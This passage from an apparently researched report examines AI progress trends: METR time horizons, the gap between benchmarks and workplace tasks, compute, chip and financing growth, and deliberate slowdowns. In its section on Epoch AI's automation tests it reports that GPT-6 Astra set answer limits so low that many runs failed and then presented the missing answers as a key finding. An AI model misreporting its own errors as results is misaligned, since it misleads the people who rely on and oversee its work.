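Part of this pattern comes from the choice of start date. A line that starts with GPT-4 includes the flat year after its launch, while a line that starts in 2024 begins when the rise does. The doubling time is about three months from Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of that flat year, to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with four and a half months from GPT-4.

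The choice of tasks also affects how strong the evidence for a speed-up looks. On METR's original tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days, but on the newer tasks it doesn't.

Adding or leaving out a few models can also change the rate. The January 2026 version had only 11 record-setting models, and joining them to the older estimates for pre-2023 models gave a slightly less straight line than before. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, reported that by 20 February, with newer models included, the doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 131 to 123 days. The newsletter's own fit to the previous six months gave 45.5 days, which would mean horizons growing about 260-fold a year. A fit to such a short period mostly reflects which models came out at its beginning and end.

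The fit from 2023 is the most useful of METR's three January estimates for measuring progress since the Bletchley summit. The fit from 2019 gives too much weight to models that were obsolete by the time of the summit, and the fit from 2024 leaves out most of the flat year. The 2023 fit still averages over a slow period and a fast one, so it may not be the best guide to the next few years.

### A lasting change or a one-off gain?

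The faster growth since 2024 may last, with horizons continuing to double about every four months, or it may be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Companies used little computing power for this kind of training at first, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and horizons might go back to doubling every seven months.

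A one-off gain would still leave AI permanently ahead of the old trend. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. At the slower rate, they would take another two years to reach that length.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning produced a series of smaller gains rather than one sudden jump. Greenblatt had thought that greatly expanding it might bring eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps despite much larger training runs, and estimated that the doubling time had shortened gradually. The smaller gains could still run out, however.

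The two readings imply different results for 2026, and so far the lasting break looks more likely. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index.

But a doubling time fitted over several years changes little when the recent trend changes. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two and a half years and then every seven months for the next five months, a line fitted to the whole period, with evenly spaced releases, would give a doubling time of about 3.7 months, too close to 3.6 to distinguish. METR's estimate therefore can't exclude a slowdown that began in mid-2026. The index is better evidence against a slowdown because it compares the newest model with a trend line fitted to earlier ones.

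### The case for superexponential growth

Another possibility is that doubling times have been getting shorter all along, and that the break in 2024 was part of this. One argument for this is based on error rates. If a task is a chain of steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially. But if models learn to notice and repair all their mistakes, they can finish tasks of any length, and the horizon has no limit.

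Cotra suggests a different route to the same result. Few tasks need a year of unbroken thought, and most long software projects consist of shorter tasks. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the parts, and they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

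A third argument compares models with people. METR requires the same success rate at every task length, but people also fail more often at long tasks. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead measures how long a task must be before people become more reliable than the model. The post argues that this length is growing hyperbolically, towards infinity at a finite date, although METR's own measure is probably growing exponentially. Both can be true because a model whose success rate falls more slowly with task length than people's will eventually match them at every length. The post accepts that the human data are too poor to give an accurate date.

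The most direct evidence of a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research was probably the main cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the assessment. Epoch AI's public index points to a smaller speed-up. It rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year, compared with the earlier trend of 14.

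One superexponential forecast has already failed. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, included a superexponential curve that reached four hours by the end of 2025. METR later estimated about 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. These results don't rule out gentler superexponential curves.

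The table shows how long it could take to tell the curves apart. Each row starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The S-curve begins at a tenth of its ceiling and at first follows an exponential that doubles every 3.6 months. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Growth from February 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
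|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 39 hours | 130 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours | 63 hours | 110 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 120 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Superexponential | 170 hours | 16,500 hours |

Each prediction for February 2027 is less than twice the one above it, so METR's usual margin of error could hide the difference between neighbouring rows. A year later, the two fast curves would be far apart from each other and from the rest. The slow exponential and the S-curve would still look alike, although the exponential would keep growing and the S-curve would have almost levelled off.

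These comparisons require tasks long enough to measure such horizons, and METR was already running short of them in February. If difficulty levels off beyond 30 hours, as Nguyen and Fithian think possible, longer tasks could also make growth look superexponential even if progress had not sped up. Their ability scores would help to distinguish this from a real speed-up, which would appear in those scores too.

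## Does progress on tests carry over to real work?

AI systems do much worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, though they have been improving at it quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and finished an estimated 46% of them, twice the share in March. Estimates based on benchmarks imply that the same models should manage far longer tasks.

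### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and how often the agents completed it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

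| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These tasks were real work that OpenAI's researchers wanted done, not tests, which makes the figures more realistic than any benchmark but also harder to interpret. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they hand over more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate even if the models stay the same. If researchers become more ambitious and hand over harder tasks, that lowers it. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

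"Without human intervention" is also a demanding standard. In earlier figures that OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in, according to The Rundown AI. An agent that fails to meet the standard may still have saved somebody most of the work. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment in research, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

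### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best available agents to do three tasks from Ho's own job (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026). Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but its version gave wrong predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a publishing system and made up the footnotes. Ho put the chance of success by the end of the year at 5% for the newsletter article and 10% for each of the other two tasks.

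Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the work against the standards they apply to human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

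Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index therefore misses a difference in real work that matters to employers.

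No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. It had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI removes every task that a model can do, the pass rate will always be zero, however much work AI has taken over, so the average scores are more informative.

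The tasks at OpenAI and Epoch AI came from inside organisations that build or study AI. Agents did much worse in a test on outside work, though that test is now dated. In 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, gave agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Nearly half of the failed submissions were below a professional standard, and over a third were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders.

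### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's November 2026 update includes tasks chosen because they require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a collection of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR 2026).

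The failure at designing evaluations is striking because METR is a demanding but realistic user of such designs, and choosing what to measure is a large part of research. But it is hard to judge how bad a score of zero is without knowing how many human researchers' designs the same staff would have found useful. The result on arguments includes a human comparison, so it is stronger evidence of a weakness, though the weakness is narrower.

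Similar weaknesses had appeared earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still help the person doing it, but in a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats this figure. The trial covered 246 tasks by 16 developers on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

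METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, concludes instead that more recent models speed developers up materially. It also explains why METR no longer trusts the trial's design. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they didn't want to risk doing without AI on work where they expected it to help. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the trial probably understated the gain.

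The other problem is that developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours without AI and three hours with it, but with AI the developer can do three tasks at the same time. The developer's output per hour doubles even though each task takes longer.

Within about a year, AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up. This is good evidence that progress has reached everyday programming, though METR could not say how large the gain was. The 2025 trial also gives a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, since the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

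### A 33-fold gap

Naam has made the most direct comparison between benchmarks and workplaces. Forecasters convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured reliably. Naam compares these estimates with horizons calculated from data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon from Google's.

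For the best model available at the start of September, the benchmark estimate is a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. An engineer who wanted an agent to succeed four times out of five could therefore trust it with about 10 minutes of work, while the benchmarks suggest more than three working days.

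Naam's comparison is strong evidence against taking benchmark horizons literally. The exact ratio is less trustworthy because METR's 80% horizons are unreliable, especially for the newest models.

### Is the gap widening?

A large gap between benchmarks and real work is compatible with fast growth in both. If horizons on both doubled every 3.6 months (METR's latest rate), a 33-fold gap would mean that real work was only about a year and a half behind benchmarks.

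Such delays exist between different kinds of benchmark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Not every field keeps pace, though. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

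Naam argues that the gap at OpenAI is in fact widening, because the company's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's success rates for the two lengths of task allow a rough check. Suppose that typical tasks in the two groups would take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. METR's formula then gives the following horizons:

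| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the same data, the length of task that agents complete half the time rose quickly, while the length they complete reliably hardly changed. This happened because agents improved more, relative to where they started, on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve relating success to task length.

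The 50% figure is the better guide to the growth rate because it is close to the lengths of the tasks it is based on. The 80% figure extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long using only two data points, so a small change in either would change it a lot. Even at 50%, the doubling time of five months is longer than METR's 3.6 months. If both rates continued for a year, the gap would nearly double. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap is widening, though more slowly than the 80% figures suggest, and the changing mix of tasks could explain some or all of the difference.

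OpenAI's data on real work cover seven months and include only two points. That isn't enough to tell whether growth is exponential, because an exponential curve can fit any two points exactly.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point, because it includes many skills that OpenAI's researchers may not need. Using a score for software engineering alone would make little difference. Lee put GPT-6 Astra's software engineering score only two points below its overall score. Each point changes the predicted horizon by about 18%, so using the lower score shortens it by less than a third.

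A stronger form of this objection is that the link between the index and time horizons comes from models with scores up to about 155, and nobody knows whether it holds ten points higher. If it doesn't, much of the 33-fold gap could come from the conversion. But this would only partly defend the charts Naam criticises, because some forecasts depend on the same conversion.

There is some evidence that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so data from those two companies may understate what AI can do. Claude Fable 5.2 easily beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's real-work tasks, though it still failed every one of them. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. But Anthropic's lead is far too small to close a 33-fold gap. Fable 5.1 scored three points above GPT-6 Astra for software engineering,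 which corresponds to a horizon about 1.6 times as long.

Anthropic could settle the question by publishing success rates like OpenAI's. Instead, it has reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, a figure based partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's heavily redacted assessment doesn't provide success rates either.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than the other two. METR's benchmark consists mostly of tasks that somebody has completed, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or lose interest halfway. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%, and its 80% horizon would not measure its ability.

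If 10% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two groups were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have been 26 minutes in October instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would have been 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap with benchmarks would have shrunk to about 12-fold. In that case, the horizon would also have doubled in about six months instead of nineteen. Impossible tasks therefore can't explain why agents do so much worse at OpenAI than on benchmarks, but they might explain why agents' reliability has seemed not to improve.

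### Training on what can be checked

The usual explanation for the gap is that companies train models most effectively on tasks with checkable results. Reinforcement learning requires a quick way to tell which of a model's attempts worked. A program can test code or check formal proofs millions of times. Nobody can check choices of research direction that way, because each may take months to prove right or wrong.

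Benchmarks need automatic scoring, so they mostly test work that a computer can check, which is also the kind of work models have trained on most heavily. They also leave out much of what makes long jobs difficult, such as the collaboration that most months-long work requires, as METR notes.

AI companies also have a much stronger financial incentive to improve at programming than at writing. Ho points out that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of roughly $70,000. Software engineers' total pay is therefore about nine times that of writers.

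This explanation fits the results from METR and Epoch AI, where models did well at coding and badly at judgment. It fits OpenAI's results less well. Agents succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for running a model, even though a computer can check whether such code works and how fast it is. They did far better at watching for problems in training runs, which seems to require more judgment. The coding tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems. Performance depends on how much a worker needs to know before starting, as well as on whether the result can be checked.

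Passing a test is also a lower standard than doing a job well. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not have accepted many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Training against such tests can raise scores without making the work acceptable to the people who use or maintain it.

### Slow adoption or limited ability?

Productivity statistics show little sign of an effect from AI so far. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. In November the economist Jason Furman described the signs of a productivity gain from AI as "debatable and not large". Yet by the beginning of 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations.

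Slow adoption, rather than weak models, could explain this. The Census Bureau reports that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and Gallup found that 16% of employees use it daily. If AI raised those employees' hourly output by 10%, and their output was otherwise typical of the workforce, total output per hour would rise by 1.6%. Spread over four years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

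At OpenAI, where people use AI most, the limit is AI's ability rather than its adoption. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of about 46 hours a day per researcher. The agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

Hong and colleagues think that limits of this kind help explain the weak economic effect, because a person must find and fix the mistakes in work that is 65% acceptable. How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a person must check the result and redo the whole task if it is wrong. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends 2.1 hours on average and saves almost a third of the time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the person spends 3.1 hours on average,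 which is longer than doing the task without the agent. The agent saves time on average only if checking takes less than 83 minutes.

The same model can therefore be valuable to a programmer who can run a test suite and useless to an analyst who has to retrace every step. OpenAI's staff mostly do work that can be tested, and in a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how much AI helped them, but an answer that large would be hard to explain if the agents did little.

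Slow adoption probably explains much of the missing productivity gains in software, since AI tools already help the people who use them most. In work that is hard to check, the tools' limited ability is the more likely cause, and wider adoption alone would not bring large gains.

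## What has driven the pace, and can it last?

Since the Bletchley summit, AI companies' spending, their chips and the computation in their largest training runs have grown exponentially, by large factors each year. Unlike ability, these inputs can be measured in standard units. But part of the progress since 2023 came from improvements that companies can make only once. Growth in computation will probably slow by about 2030, because the money and chips it needs are becoming large relative to the whole economy. Researchers disagree about how much of that slowdown better algorithms could offset.

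### How fast the inputs grow

Most of these rates come from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The data-centre power rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of new AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
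| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

Higher spending explains most of the growth in training computation. A company that spends 3.5 times as much, on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, gets 5.2 times the computation. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

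Other estimates put the growth in training computation at 4 to 4.5 times a year. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies computation by about 3,000, the figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while fourfold growth multiplies it by about 1,000. Outsiders also have little data on how companies have trained their closed models since early 2025. Even well-measured rates can change quickly. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, more than twice as fast as it has since.

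### Effective compute

Better methods let a company train an equally capable model with less computation. Researchers multiply training computation by this gain in efficiency to get *effective compute*. If computation grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold (4 × 3) and doubles every 3.3 months. After three years at those rates, it has grown 1,728-fold, with a factor of 64 from more computation and a factor of 27 from better methods.

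Genewein and colleagues reach a similar figure using a different method. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for chip performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds another factor of three for improvements that companies make after the main training run, which brings the total above thirtyfold. That factor comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

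Efficiency is the least certain part of the calculation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that it improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, that range compounds to between eightfold and 125,000-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of models that anyone can download. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research group MIRI, suggests that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold a year. That figure may overstate progress at the frontier, where companies have no stronger model to learn from.

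The estimates differ so much because they rest on few models, and companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison over a year would imply that training efficiency grew by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

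### Why steady gains need exponential inputs

In the scaling law that Amodei helped to publish in 2020, a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

Here L is the error, C is the computation and C0 is a constant. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Later versions of the formula add a minimum error, because no model can predict text perfectly.

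If effective compute grows twelvefold every year, the error falls by about 12% every year. If a company instead goes from 1 unit of effective compute to 12 in the first year and then adds 11 more each year, the error falls by about 12% in the first year, 3% in the second and 2% in the third. The error therefore keeps falling at a steady rate only if the inputs grow exponentially.

The formula doesn't measure how much ability improves when error falls. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, so if effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, each tenfold increase has added about 13 points. If so, exponential growth in inputs has produced linear growth in the index and exponential growth in time horizons. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges but have sometimes broken down. Amodei thinks the laws need to hold for only "a year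 or two longer" for AI to amount to a country of geniuses.

### Four sources of progress since 2023

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 found that they had so far. Companies can repeat more of the past gains from some of these than from others.

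Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, can continue to bring gains as long as computation and data grow, but not every advance has come from it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

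Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check produced the reasoning models of 2024. On some benchmarks, these models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind all of today's leading language models. Ho estimates that the gain on tests such as GPQA was equivalent to using roughly ten times as much computation.

Companies can't repeat the introduction of reasoning models, or part of the growth that followed. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training computation, and the total grows fivefold a year. If the share rises to 50% within a year, the computation for reinforcement learning grows 250-fold. In the next year it could grow at most tenfold, even if reinforcement learning took all the training computation, and at a constant share it would grow only fivefold. Companies don't publish the share, so outsiders can't tell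 precisely when this growth will slow, but Epoch AI's index showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

More computation per answer lets a model reason at length, or try several approaches and choose the best. The first increases were cheap because answers had cost so little. Later increases cost much more, but *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At the slower rate, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost $200 in a year and $8 in three years. This source of progress can therefore continue until an answer costs more than it is worth to the customer.

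Giving an agent a tool, such as file access, a web browser or a place to keep notes, brings a one-off gain, like the jump in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. But companies may keep finding new tools and techniques. Ho cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues in which individual improvements of this kind, made after training, were usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation.

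### Money and chips

The leading companies have outgrown the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than total supply.

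Quadrupling the total supply of computing power every year would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. If the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It expects growth in computation to slow within a few years but not to hit a "wall", because companies could keep adding and improving chips on a flat budget.

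Until then, borrowing can probably cover the gap. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annual revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Most of the loans depended on support from larger companies. In the biggest deal, the chip company Broadcom promised to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt.

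The deals are good evidence that funding will remain available at the scale of tens of billions of dollars, but much weaker evidence that it will at the scale of trillions. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that investment by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in late 2026. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, argues that the market has not yet shown enough use or cash generation to justify the debt.

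Shortages already limit how many AI chips companies can buy, even if they have the money. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the tightest constraint in late 2024 was advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to memory. In 2025 it became high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Production of the processors themselves may be the next constraint. But the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced production capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could still outbid makers of phones and computers for more of it.

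The length of training runs is a less obvious limit. Companies have lengthened them by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training computation would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

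### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that getting enough electricity will add months rather than years to construction times, although many people in the industry regard it as the main obstacle. The paper projects that American AI data centres will need about 100 gigawatts by 2030, when the largest training runs might need 4 to 16 gigawatts each. Two of the biggest turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then, though not all for AI or for America. Data centres that cut back when demand peaks could also use about 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the existing grid. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in a frontier data centre, so companies can afford to pay extra for electricity.

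New American power plants and data centres do face delays, however. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median wait to connect a new power plant to the grid has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and some transformers now take four or five years to arrive.

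Electricity has not yet held back the frontier. The leading companies avoid the longest queues for grid connections by installing their own gas turbines, and the size of the largest data centre has kept doubling every ten months. Electricity could matter more once these companies have taken up most of the spare chips, because delays across the industry would then limit them too.

### Training data

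AI companies may run short of human-written text for training before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, found that training datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year, and suggested that companies would need more images, video and text generated by AI. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is more pessimistic, saying there is plausibly too little text for the computation available in 2026, and likely to be far too little in 2028 to 2030.

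A shortage of text would hurt pretraining most. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts, so companies can in effect turn computation into data. But they still need problems with checkable answers, which are hard to find for work that calls for judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments for models.

### Can algorithms make up the difference?

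If growth in computation slows, the effect on progress depends on how fast efficiency grows. The table starts from the earlier example, in which computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Its last column assumes that Epoch AI's index keeps rising by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

| Computation | Efficiency | Effective compute | Index points a year |
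|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 14 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10 |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 6 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 14 |

People who expect a marked slowdown think efficiency gains depend on increasing computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. In its experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using a couple of old ones at larger scales, and it would stop if training runs stopped growing.

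But the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the largest figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data, which may account for much of the gain in efficiency. In one early case, researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, BERT. The small model kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed 3% of the training computation. GPT-5 is further evidence that progress doesn't depend only on computation, since it improved on GPT-4.5 while using less.

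Ho expects shortages of computation to slow progress sharply even if AI does the research, though others think AI's own contribution to algorithms could overcome this. A partial offset seems most likely, because a full one would require efficiency to start improving twice as fast just when companies had less computation for experiments. But efficiency gains are unlikely to disappear. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper each year.

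### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also slow AI deliberately, but their efforts have so far had little effect on the frontier. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment with human intentions. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

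Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one training run by six weeks sets progress back by far less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and its competitors haven't stopped. A delay that applied to every leading company, or to research as well as training, could have a much larger effect.

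American controls on chip exports mainly slow Chinese companies. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until the United States restricted sales at the end of 2024. American chip designers then took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, so the controls may have eased the shortage for frontier AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

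A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had used data centres abroad to get round the earlier controls. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. The best Chinese models already trail the American ones by some months, so this would widen China's lag but would not necessarily change when the first model matches human cognition.

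## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

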